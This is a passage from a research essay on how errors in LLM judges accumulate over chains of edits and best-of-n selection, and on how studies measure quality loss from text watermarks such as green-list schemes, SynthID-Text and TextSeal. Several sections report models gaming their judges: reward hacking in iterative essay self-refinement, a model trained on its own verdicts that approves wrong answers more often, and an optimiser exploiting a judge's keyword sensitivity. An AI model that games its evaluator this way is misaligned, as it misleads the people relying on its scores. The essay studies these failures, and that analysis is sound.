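*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives a similar relation for AI systems that search for new knowledge. Once such a system has made the easy discoveries, good candidates become rare, and a judge that was accurate enough at the start begins to approve mostly errors. To keep errors below 5% of approvals with T = 0.9, F can be as high as 19% when p = 0.8 but only 1.2% when p = 0.2. A long run of edits could have the same problem, because fewer of the possible next changes are acceptable once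 a text has lost nearly all the quality that the filter allows it to lose.

### Many approved changes

If the judge's errors are independent and nothing ever repairs the damage, the example judge leaves a text undamaged after n approved changes with probability (12/13)ⁿ. That is 45% after 10 changes and 2% after 50. The table compares this judge with some others, keeping p at 0.8:

| Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Proposals per approval | Bad share of approvals | Undamaged after 10 | Undamaged after 50 |
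|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 1.3 | 7.7% | 45% | 2% |
| 45% | 15% | 2.6 | 7.7% | 45% | 2% |
| 45% | 30% | 2.4 | 14.3% | 21% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 3% | 1.4 | 0.8% | 92% | 66% |
| 45% | 0% | 2.8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The judge in the last row rejects more than half of the good changes, which does no harm except to slow the process. False approvals lower the quality of the text, but false rejections only add time if F is zero. The third judge is as likely as the first to approve a bad change and more likely to reject a good one. Its results are worse because bad changes get extra chances to pass while the process waits for a good one to be approved.

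When there is no second attempt, false rejections also lose good output as well as time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that when a software repair agent had one attempt at each problem, screening its work with a model reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the screening removed correct repairs and there was nothing to replace them.

Over a long run, the judge must approve very few bad changes. To have an even chance of making 1,000 approved changes without a bad one, only about one approval in 1,440 can be bad. If 80% of proposed changes are good (p = 0.8) and the judge approves 90% of those (T = 0.9), it can approve no more than about 0.25% of the bad changes.

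Real edits don't fit the assumptions behind these figures. For example, errors are probably correlated, because a judge that doesn't understand a topic will miss many mistakes about it. Suppose that 1% of approved changes are bad in half of the texts and 14.4% are bad in the other half. The average is still 7.7%, but about 30% of texts now have no bad changes after 50 approved changes, instead of 2%. The average number of bad changes per text is still nearly four, so the texts with any bad changes have more of them.

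Later changes can also repair damage. If each approved change has a 5% chance of fixing a damaged text and a 7.7% chance of damaging a good one, the share of undamaged texts falls to 55% after 10 changes and eventually levels off at about 39%. Rewriting a whole paragraph might well remove an earlier mistake, but swapping a single word elsewhere in the text won't.

Finally, damage gets easier to detect as it grows. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge comparing pairs of answers picked the better one 66.3% of the time when the gap in quality was small and 94.1% of the time when it was large. But detecting damage late doesn't undo it, because each edit in Zhang and colleagues' procedure builds on the last approved text. If the judge approves "releases" in the dough answer and only objects to it three edits later, it will reject every new candidate until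 one happens to fix the word. The damaged text remains the current version until then, unless the procedure goes back to an earlier one.

The Sandcastles results show that multiplying a judge's precision by itself once per edit can greatly underestimate how many texts keep their quality. InternLM's approval precision on the benchmark was 65.7%, and 0.657 multiplied by itself 150 times is practically zero. Yet readers found that 47.8% of the texts had kept their quality after runs of 150 edits. The benchmark precision describes whole edited texts compared with their originals, so it can't be used as the chance that a single edit is harmless. If each edit had an independent chance of doing lasting damage, a chance of about 0.5% would explain the readers' result.

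### Checking against the previous version or the original

A filter can compare each new version with the one before it or with the original. Suppose an essay's quality is 80 out of 100, each change lowers it by one point, and the judge can't detect a loss smaller than two points. If the judge compares each version with the previous one, it accepts the first 20 changes, and the essay's quality falls to 60. If it compares each version with the original, it accepts the first change but rejects the second, which brings the total loss to two points.

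Avestimehr and colleagues prove a similar result for models that retrain on their own approved output. Small shifts can add up without limit unless there is a fixed reference. With a reference, each round keeps only a fraction ρ of the earlier drift and adds at most g, so drift that starts at zero can never exceed g / (1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, that limit is 10g. The theorem is about retraining, so it is only an analogy for edited text.

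*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. Losing 1.4% of the remaining content each time would have the same result, and a judge might easily overlook a loss that small. But the errors were sparse and severe, so a judge comparing each version with the previous one might have caught some of them.

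Comparing with the original doesn't prevent all loss either, since a filter may use up whatever loss it allows, as InternLM did in Sandcastles.

A filter could instead accept a new version only if it is clearly better than the last one accepted. Kim (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, using a model that turned pictures of tables into HTML and revised each table seven times. The same model scored each version from 0 to 100, and a program measured how close it was to the correct table. On 476 financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over the seven revisions.

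Requiring a higher score didn't help with those tables. With margins of up to 40 points, the accepted versions were still slightly worse on average than the first attempts, and with margins of 60 or more the rule accepted no revisions. On a second set of 272 mixed tables, a 20-point margin achieved 44.5% of the possible improvement, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. When the judge scored the same table three times, all three scores matched only 68.6% of the time, so a large gain in score could be due to chance.

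Improving the proposed changes did help. When Kim told the model to keep the table's structure unless the picture clearly called for a change, severe losses fell from 17 of the 476 financial tables to 4. Some of this may be specific to tables, where one misplaced cell can break the structure. Requiring a change to win by a set margin would also be a poor rule for harmless edits to prose, because they are nearly always ties.

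### The ceiling on trying again

False approvals limit what a process can achieve even when it starts afresh each time and no damage accumulates. Suppose a model writes answers until the judge approves one, with at most N attempts. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a good answer is

(pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pT + (1 − p)F

As the number of attempts grows, the chance that the judge approves at least one approaches 1, but the share of approvals that are good stays the same. Suppose 20% of attempts are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If the first approved text is kept, the chance of ending up with a good one is 18% with one attempt and 40% with up to five, but it can never exceed 43%.

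Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit that an imperfect judge places on accuracy when models make repeated attempts at writing code. They had models write many programs for each task, used the task's ordinary tests as the judge, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find out which programs worked. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models catch up.

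Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts were worth making if each attempt was free. When a wrong program that passed did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. Later attempts are riskier because the easy tasks are already finished, and a larger share of the programs that pass on hard tasks are wrong. If wrong programs did enough harm, it was best to make no attempts.

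The ordinary tests in this setup never rejected a correct program, but judges of prose sometimes reject good text. The ceiling comes from the arithmetic, so it applies to any judge that sometimes approves bad work, though the best number of attempts would differ.

F also depends on which model wrote the text. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that ordinary tests passed from 1.5% of the wrong programs (for Vicuna 7B) to 31% (for GPT-4o). Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, although a larger share of their passing programs is correct. Adjusting the threshold may solve this problem for judges that give scores. On mathematics questions, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from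 the larger model. A threshold set on one model's edits may therefore be wrong for another's.

### Asking the same judge again

Iyengar shows that when a judge's verdicts are partly random, asking it several times and taking the majority can backfire. In one example, 40% of the answers are good. The judge always approves 90% of these and never approves the rest. Of the bad answers, 60% are convincing enough that the judge approves them on 75% of calls. It approves the other bad answers on 5% of calls.

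On a single call, the judge approves 90% of the good answers and 47% of the bad ones, so 56.1% of approved answers are good. With a majority vote over a large number of calls, the judge approves every convincing bad answer. This raises its approval rate for bad answers to 60%, while the rate for good answers stays at 90%, so the share of approved answers that are good falls to 50.0%.

The result depends on how voting affects the good answers. If the judge instead approves each good answer on 60% of calls, the majority approves all of them, and the share of good answers rises from 46.0% to 52.6%. Majority voting lowers that share when it multiplies false approvals by a larger factor than correct ones.

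A filter could also require every call to approve. The last column below applies that rule to Iyengar's two examples, with three calls:

| How the judge treats good answers | One call | Majority of many calls | All three calls approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves 90%, never approves 10% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 70.3% |
| Approves each on 60% of calls | 46.0% | 52.6% | 36.3% |

The best rule for one judge is the worst for the other, so choosing a rule requires a set of labelled texts and several of the judge's verdicts on each. If a judge always returns the same verdict on a given text, the choice of rule doesn't matter, because the extra calls add no information.

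Extra calls to real judges gave mixed results. Iyengar sent each call to one of eight judges at random and compared a single call with a majority vote of nine. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the extra calls reduced the good share on 61% of the problems, though the average hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers to these problems got past at least six of the eight judges. On difficult science questions, the extra calls raised the average good share from 56.9% to 63.8%. Because the calls went to different models, the test doesn't show the effect of calling one judge repeatedly.

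### Selecting hard on a judge's score

Developers often go beyond filtering out low-scoring texts and keep only the highest-scoring of many candidates, or train a model to score as high as possible. This favours texts that the judge overrates. Suppose each score is the text's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. A text that scores four points above average will then typically be two points better than average and overrated by two points.

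Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Since human ratings were too expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then used the small ones to pick the best of n responses. As n increased, the true score of the chosen response rose at first and later fell. The curve fitted

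true gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α measures how fast quality improves at first, β measures how fast overrating offsets that improvement, and the gain is largest at d = α / (2β). Because d grows slowly, from about 1.2 at n = 10 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, reaching the peak can take very many candidates.

Gao and colleagues point out that simple random error can't explain the fall in quality. It makes the gains smaller than they look, but the top-scoring text is still better on average. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as a rare feature that the judge greatly overrates. If one response in 1,000 has a flaw that adds ten points to its score, a batch of 10 will almost never include one, while a batch of 5,000 almost certainly will.

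Training the judge on more data improves the results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The largest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by about 40%. They also used a larger model as the standard of true quality, so neither study shows where quality would peak for human readers.

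Ordinary measures of agreement can overstate how much a judge helps with this kind of choice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but using them to pick the best of four answers captured only 21% of the possible improvement. Most of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers overall. This doesn't help a judge compare answers to the same prompt, which is what a judge of edits always does.

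Training a model against a judge can make the judge worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Its false approval rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. The inflation disappeared when training rewarded correct answers instead, so it was caused by training on the judge's verdicts rather than by training in general.

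An optimiser can find a judge's weakness without prior information about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that found a judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, although nothing in the optimiser's history pointed to them. Using those keywords raised the score more easily than doing the task more precisely.

The closest experiment with ordinary prose comes from an older paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times, using scores and advice from a second copy of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were rising by the end.

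Pan and colleagues also had a copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also shrank when the writer and the judge were given different amounts of the history. The problem therefore seems to have come at least partly from the two models sharing a conversation. A judge given only the current edited text should be less vulnerable to it.

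Newer judges still overrate some kinds of prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked judges to compare sections of academic papers by human experts with versions by GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Depending on the setup, the judges preferred the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. The researchers assumed the expert's version was better, which won't be true of every section. If it usually is, keeping only the text these judges score highest would push writing away from how experts write. Criteria tuned on a separate set of expert writing reversed the preference on new papers, so the bias can be changed.

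### What this means for the watermark dispute

Zhang and colleagues' theorem avoids these problems because it assumes a judge that never errs, which makes F zero. With a real judge, the long walk that removes the watermark creates another problem. Once the walk is long enough that its outcome no longer depends on the starting text, starting from a good text no longer helps. The result then depends on how many good and bad texts the judge would approve in total.

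Suppose the walk can reach 1,000 degraded versions of a text for every good one, and the judge approves all of the good versions and 1% of the degraded ones. The judge will then approve ten degraded versions for each good one. If the walk spends equal time on every approved version, it has about a 9% chance of ending on a good one. Nobody knows the real ratio of degraded to good versions, and a model that proposes sensible edits should rarely visit most of the degraded ones. But a false approval rate that looks excellent on a test set could still be too high for a walk as long as the theorem requires.

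The walks in Sandcastles never got that far, since a model could always match the edited text to its original. For shorter runs like these, the number of approved changes matters as much as the judge. That supports Zhang and colleagues' side of the argument, because a few large changes give the judge fewer chances to err than hundreds of small ones. This fits with the Sandcastles results, where readers had a much lower opinion of single-word edits than of whole-document rewrites. Modest progress in judging could also have a large effect. In the earlier example, cutting F from 30% to 3% raised the chance of surviving 50 changes from 2% to 66%.

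Over-optimisation is probably a smaller problem for random edits than for training, because the edits aren't chosen to exploit the judge's weaknesses and the filter doesn't select the highest score. It still affects any second check, because every bad text that reaches the second judge has already passed the first. If 40% of the finished texts are good, a second judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 would raise the good share to 86%. But if half of the bad texts pass the second judge too, the good share rises only to 55%.

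## Measuring what a watermark costs in quality

A developer can measure how a watermark affects text quality by having a judge compare a model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to the same prompts. Occasional wrong verdicts do less harm here than in a long series of edits, because only the average matters. The average loss can still be hard to detect, because it may be tiny and two answers to the same prompt often differ in quality even without a watermark.

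### Why some watermarks should lower quality and others shouldn't

The green-list scheme changes a model's word probabilities by adding a bonus of δ to each green word's score. This multiplies the word's odds against any red word by e^δ, which is about 7 for a bonus of 2 and 55 for a bonus of 4. Suppose that after "The gluten" a model gives "traps" a 95% chance and "releases", the wrong word, a 5% chance. If "releases" is green and "traps" is red, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of "releases" to 28%, and a bonus of 4 to 74%.

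*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) calls schemes of this kind distortion-based. Distortion-free schemes do not change the model's probabilities. A model already uses random numbers to choose its words, and these schemes derive those numbers from the secret key.

The Gumbel-max watermark, the simplest to follow, uses the key and the last few tokens to give each candidate word a random-looking number R between 0 and 1. If the model gives a word probability p, the word's score is R^(1/p), and the watermark picks the word with the highest score. Suppose "traps" has probability 0.95 and R = 0.30, while "releases" has probability 0.05 and R = 0.90. Their scores are 0.30^(1/0.95) = 0.28 and 0.90^(1/0.05) = 0.12, so the watermark picks "traps". "Releases" would have needed an R of about 0.94. Over all possible keys, "releases" is chosen exactly 5% of the time,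 as it would be without a watermark. The detector recomputes the R values and checks whether those of the chosen words are unusually high.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, chooses each token by tournament instead. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, gives each a score derived from the key, and advances the higher-scoring candidate in each match. These scores are unrelated to quality, so in the distortion-free setting the winner is distributed like a single ordinary draw when averaged over keys. Another setting distorts the probabilities to strengthen the watermark's signal.

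Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, write the guarantee as

average over keys of P(next word | context, key) = P(next word | context)

where the right-hand side is the original model's probability. The guarantee has limits. It covers one word at a time, and a whole answer can still be distorted if the same few tokens appear twice in it. The key then produces the same numbers again, which pushes the model towards the same next word and can trap it in a loop. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a remedy, which is to switch the watermark off whenever a context repeats.

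The guarantee also holds only on average over keys, while a provider may use only one. Under Gumbel-max, a given key and context always produce the same word. Suppose a million people ask why dough rises and every answer is identical up to "The gluten". An unwatermarked model will write "releases" next in about 50,000 of the answers, while a watermarked one will write it in all of them or none, depending on the key. SynthID-Text and TextSeal add randomness to avoid this extreme, but Wu and colleagues prove that no detectable watermark can fully preserve the model's distribution when people repeat a prompt under a fixed key. If it did, the text would carry no information about the key, and the watermark could not be detected.

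They also measured quality on 1,000 prompts for each task. Some of the results are below. ITS-Edit is another distortion-free scheme, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Watermark | Perplexity of summaries (lower is better) | BLEU of translations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.39 | 20.2 |
| Green list, bonus of 0.5 | 6.52 | 20.6 |
| Green list, bonus of 1 | 6.85 | 19.9 |
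| Green list, bonus of 2 | 8.37 | 17.9 |
| SynthID-Text | 6.37 | 20.4 |
| ITS-Edit | 6.58 | 18.0 |

The green list reduces quality more as the bonus grows, though the loss is hard to see at 0.5, and SynthID-Text has no visible loss. ITS-Edit is distortion-free in theory when averaged over keys, but it lost about as much BLEU as the strongest green list in the table, so even distortion-free schemes need testing. One possible reason for the loss is that ITS-Edit takes its random numbers from a fixed list, so a single test samples too few keys for the average to hold.

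### The early judge studies

*New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (Singh and Zou, 2023) was among the first papers to use a model judge to measure how watermarking affects text quality. Llama 2 7B continued 1,003 openings from encyclopedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, once with a green-list watermark and once without. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the unwatermarked text better in 67.4% of pairs and the watermarked text better in 25.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

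The judge saw each pair once, in random order, so position bias favoured neither side on average. The bias still causes wrong verdicts, but these pull the result towards an even split, so they can't explain a gap this large. The bonus was 4, large enough to make "releases" the more likely word in the example above. At a bonus of 2, the judge had much more trouble telling the two kinds of text apart.

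GPT-3.5 marked the watermarked text down mainly for coherence. It rated the two texts equally accurate in more than half of the pairs, which could mean that the watermark rarely caused factual errors or that GPT-3.5 rarely detected them. GPT-4 preferred the unwatermarked text even more often, in 75% of a subset of 200 pairs. Singh and Zou took this as a sign that larger models are more discerning, which may well be right, but they had no human ratings to check it against.

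Their most surprising result was for EXP-Edit, a distortion-free scheme. The judge preferred the unwatermarked text by 67.5% to 25.3%, almost exactly the same margin as for the strong green list. If the scheme works as designed, there should be no gap on average over keys. The experiment used only one key, so an unlucky key could have caused some of the gap. But Wu and colleagues found no loss from EXP-Edit on summaries or translations, so the cause could also be another difference between the two sets of text, such as the sampling settings. Testing several keys would have helped to separate these explanations.

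A comparison between watermarks is unfair if one is much easier to detect than the other. In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore tuned four watermarks until their detectors caught the same share of watermarked texts, either about 70% or about 95%, averaged over nine tasks. GPT-4 compared Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in random order. Without a watermark, Llama won 54.7% of these comparisons. With one, it won between 0.2% and 1.1% at the 95% setting and between 4.1% and 19.0% at the 70% setting, depending on the watermark.

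These losses are very large, but the way the watermarks were tuned exaggerated them. Some of the nine tasks called for answers of only two or three words, which hold almost no watermark, so detecting a large share of them required a very strong watermark. On the 805 longer answers, the detectors already caught 93% to 97% of the watermarked texts at the "70%" setting. For one green-list watermark, moving to the "95%" setting raised detection on these answers from 95.4% to 99.4% and cut the win rate from 19.0% to 0.6%. A developer who cared only about longer answers could have used a weaker watermark than either setting produced.

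Tu and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against those of people. Three annotators voted on 100 answers from each of five versions of the model, for 1,500 votes in all. Each annotator's kappa with GPT-4 was above 0.6, about the same as between the annotators. The annotators also gave the unwatermarked model a win rate of 50.3%, close to GPT-4's figure. This is good evidence that GPT-4 detected large losses, but little evidence about whether it could detect losses of a point or two, because the smallest drop in the test was more than 35 points.

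Molenda, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *WaterJudge*, plotted quality against detectability for many watermark settings, so that developers could look for one with good detection and little quality loss. They varied the green list from 0.1% to 90% of the vocabulary and the bonus from 0.5 to 8. FLAN-T5, a small open model, compared each watermarked text with its unwatermarked counterpart in both orders. The quality score was the average probability it gave that the watermarked text was better, so 0.5 meant no preference.

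On 1,024 summaries, the score for BART, a small summarization model, fell to 0.28 at the most extreme watermark setting, while the score for the much larger Zephyr 7B fell only to 0.44. Some settings for Zephyr gave good detection and a score near 0.5. A stronger model presumably has more acceptable words to choose from, so a watermark can influence its choices with less loss of quality.

Molenda and colleagues had no human ratings either. Their judge's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with two automatic metrics designed to match human judgment. But the settings ranged from almost no watermark to one strong enough to ruin the text, and any reasonable measure would put those in roughly the same order. The correlation is therefore little evidence that the judge could do the harder task of telling a harmless setting from a slightly damaging one.

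| | Order of the texts | Watermark strength | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Zou | Random, one verdict per pair | Bonus of 4, with further tests at 2 and 8 | None |
| Tu and colleagues | Random, one verdict per pair | Tuned to 70% or 95% average detection | 1,500 votes |
| Molenda and colleagues | Both orders, averaged | Bonuses from 0.5 to 8 | None |

### The live test of SynthID-Text

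In the largest test, published in *Nature* in 2024, Google's researchers relied on users' ratings instead of a model judge. They compared ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, about 20 million responses in all. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that they found no statistically significant decline in the feedback measures.

Most people never rate a chatbot's answer, so there were presumably far fewer than 20 million ratings, but there could still have been enough to reveal a small loss in quality. If 1% of the responses were rated, each group would have about 100,000 ratings. If 80% of those were positive, the test would have a good chance of detecting a drop of half a percentage point in that share.

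User ratings can miss losses in quality, though. A user sees one answer and has nothing to compare it to, and someone who asks why dough rises may not know that "releases" is wrong. An average can also hide a loss that affects only some kinds of text. If ratings fell by ten points on 2% of the responses, the overall figure would fall by only 0.2 points. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the evaluation itself and reported only aggregate results, so outsiders can't look for such cases. The result is strong evidence against a loss that ordinary users would notice, but weaker evidence about errors that only an expert would catch.

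### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose a watermark does slight damage, so that a perfect judge would prefer the unwatermarked text in 51% of pairs and the watermarked text in 49%. With n pairs and no ties, the observed share typically varies by about 0.5/√n from one sample to the next. A standard test at the 5% level requires the share to be at least 1.96 times that far from one half. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, the true share has to be another 0.84 times that far out. If d is the distance of the true share from one half, the number of pairs needed is

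n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

With d = 0.01, this comes to 19,600.

A real judge makes errors, so the comparison requires more pairs. If the judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, it will prefer the unwatermarked text in 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.2 = 50.6% of pairs. That is 0.006 above one half instead of 0.01, which raises the number of pairs required to about 54,400.

| True preference for unwatermarked text | Pairs needed, perfect judge | Pairs needed, judge that reverses 20% of verdicts |
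|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 54,400 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 13,600 |
| 55% | 784 | 2,178 |
| 60% | 196 | 544 |

Correcting for the judge's known error rates would turn the 50.6% back into 51%, but it would widen the margin of error by the same factor, so it wouldn't reduce the number of pairs needed. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders helps if position bias causes the reversals. Neither this nor adding more pairs helps if the judge misses the damage entirely, which is a real possibility because judges seem to give little weight to word choice.

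The early studies compared enough pairs to detect the large quality losses they found. Later watermarks are meant to reduce quality little or not at all, so detecting any loss depends heavily on how many pairs a study compares.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Sander and colleagues at Meta ran a human comparison of text with and without TextSeal, a distortion-free watermark that switches at random between two keys. They generated 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, and three qualified annotators compared each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. By majority vote, the watermarked answer won 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times. The other 4,737 pairs (79%) were ties.

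Ties make it easier to rule out a given overall loss, because they add no random wins or losses. Detecting a lead of two percentage points over all pairs takes 19,600 pairs without ties, but only about 4,100 when 79% are ties. The win rate for watermarked text was 0.4 points higher than for unwatermarked text, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.4.

The researchers also used an equivalence test, which assumes a difference larger than some margin until the data rule it out. An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no difference, so a small study will tend to find "no significant difference" whether or not one exists. With a margin of five points, TextSeal passed overall and in four of the five languages. It narrowly failed in Arabic, where the interval was wider.

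This is good evidence that any loss visible to readers is small. But some ties may reflect faults the annotators missed, as in Sandcastles, and three different verdicts from the three annotators also counted as a tie. On two coding benchmarks, where a program checks the answers, average accuracy was about two points lower with the watermark. Many of the failures came from leaving out a line that imports a needed component. Sander and colleagues found that changing the random seed also produces differences of this size, so the watermark may not have been the cause.

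Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open models. They compared watermarked with unwatermarked text, and also compared unwatermarked texts that differed only in the random seed, to show how large a difference can appear without a watermark. The judge rated most pairs as ties. The win rates for the two models were 0.501 (95% confidence interval 0.484 to 0.518) and 0.515 (0.490 to 0.540), where 0.5 means no preference, and the watermark's effect was no larger than the seed's. The second interval is still consistent with a 54% to 46% preference. On code, the watermark lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

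A similar control would have made Singh and Zou's result for EXP-Edit much easier to interpret. If two unwatermarked sets had also split 67% to 25%, the cause would have been the comparison method rather than the watermark.

Other evaluations relied on model judges alone, and their prompts limit what the results show. In *MirrorMark* (2026), GPT-4o scored watermarked texts on coherence, clarity, naturalness and overall quality, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of unwatermarked text. But the prompt told the judge to focus solely on linguistic fluency. The sentence "The gluten releases the gas, so the dough swells" is false but fluent, so a judge that followed the prompt should not lower its score.

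In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, GPT-4o mini compared each pair of texts in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The score is the watermark's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of pairs. As with the GPT-4 averages in Zhang and colleagues' study, the score will be near zero if the judge usually chooses a text by its position. If it did so in 70% of pairs, a real difference of 20 points would appear as 6. A score near zero is therefore stronger evidence that the watermark preserves quality when the judge rarely flips its verdict after the texts are swapped.

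*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presents a green-list watermark for models that fill in words in any order instead of from left to right. Across 600 responses from one model, GPT-4o's average score fell from 8.95 to between 8.43 and 8.60, depending on the setting. They call this impact minimal, which is a generous description. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 59.4% to between 53.7% and 56.0%, and they acknowledge that this drop can be "non-negligible". Someone who saw only the judge's scores might have underestimated how much the watermark harmed the model's output.

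### Whether authenticity is quality

In one study, the judge slightly preferred the watermarked text. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) presents a watermark that can carry a hidden identifier, such as a user number, in a short product review or social media post. The watermark gives favoured words a bonus of 6, which multiplies a word's odds by about 400. Gemma 4 31B compared watermarked and unwatermarked texts in random order and preferred the watermarked text by 49.0% to 39.7% at 127 tokens, and by 53.7% to 43.4% at 200 tokens.

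The judge rated the text's "social authenticity" (how believable it was as a review or post by a real person), not its overall quality. Authenticity is part of quality for such a prompt, since a review that reads like an advertisement is a poor review. But damage can make a text more believable. The researchers suggest that the watermark pushed the model away from its most predictable phrasing, which made the text seem a little less machine-written. Clumsy wording or an odd claim could have the same effect.

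One of their watermarked samples is a review of a KitchenAid stand mixer that praises how easily it switches between "dough and bread modes". Stand mixers don't have these modes. A real customer might write something just as confused, so the mistake might not lower the authenticity score, but it makes the review less useful to someone deciding whether to buy the mixer. The unwatermarked model may make similar mistakes, and we can't tell from the authenticity scores which version makes more.

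The comparison has two other weaknesses. The watermarked texts always used the highest-scoring word after the bonus, while the unwatermarked ones used ordinary random sampling, so the judge may have been responding to the sampling method rather than to the watermark. With about 150 texts of each kind, a judge with no preference would produce gaps this large about one time in five. In a separate test with thousands of texts from another model, the watermark roughly doubled the median perplexity, from 4.22 to 9.58. Perplexity is a poor measure of quality, but a change that large is a reason to test accuracy and usefulness directly before concluding that the watermark is harmless.

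### What "no significant difference" can mean

Suppose a judge compares 300 pairs and splits them evenly, 150 to 150. The 95% confidence interval for its preference runs from about 44% to 56%. If the judge reverses 20% of its verdicts, the interval for the true preference widens to about 41% to 59%. If the true preference were 51% to 49%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 6% of the time, barely more often than the 5% expected when there is no difference. Even with a perfect judge, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if it were about 58% to 42% or stronger.

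A finding of "no significant difference" across a few hundred texts therefore rules out damage as large as Singh and Zou reported, provided that the judge can detect such damage and is asked about quality. The finding is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of several points, which a company serving millions of people would want to know about.

Smaller studies can show even less. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2024), in *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o rate texts for 20 prompts from 1 to 5. Fluency averaged 3.20 without a watermark, 3.10 with their own watermark and 3.00 with SynthID-Text. They concluded that their watermark nearly matched unwatermarked text and outperformed SynthID-Text, but the ratings varied so much that each difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points either way. Their human study had 12 raters but only five texts of each kind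 from each model, so a single bad text could have changed the result.

Reporting the confidence interval, or the largest loss consistent with the data, avoids the problem. It also forces researchers to say how much loss they would accept. Some users would accept none. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark based on SynthID-Text for new Claude models, saying it "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of responses. Gruber (2026) replied in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that it is unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality for a watermark.

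No finite sample can show that a loss is exactly zero. Even with a perfect judge, detecting a preference of 50.1% to 49.9% would take nearly two million comparisons. A claim of zero loss has to rest on the mathematics of a distortion-free scheme and on evidence that the company's settings meet its conditions. Anthropic has not released matched outputs from Claude with and without the watermark, so outside researchers can't yet run even a small comparison on the model people use.
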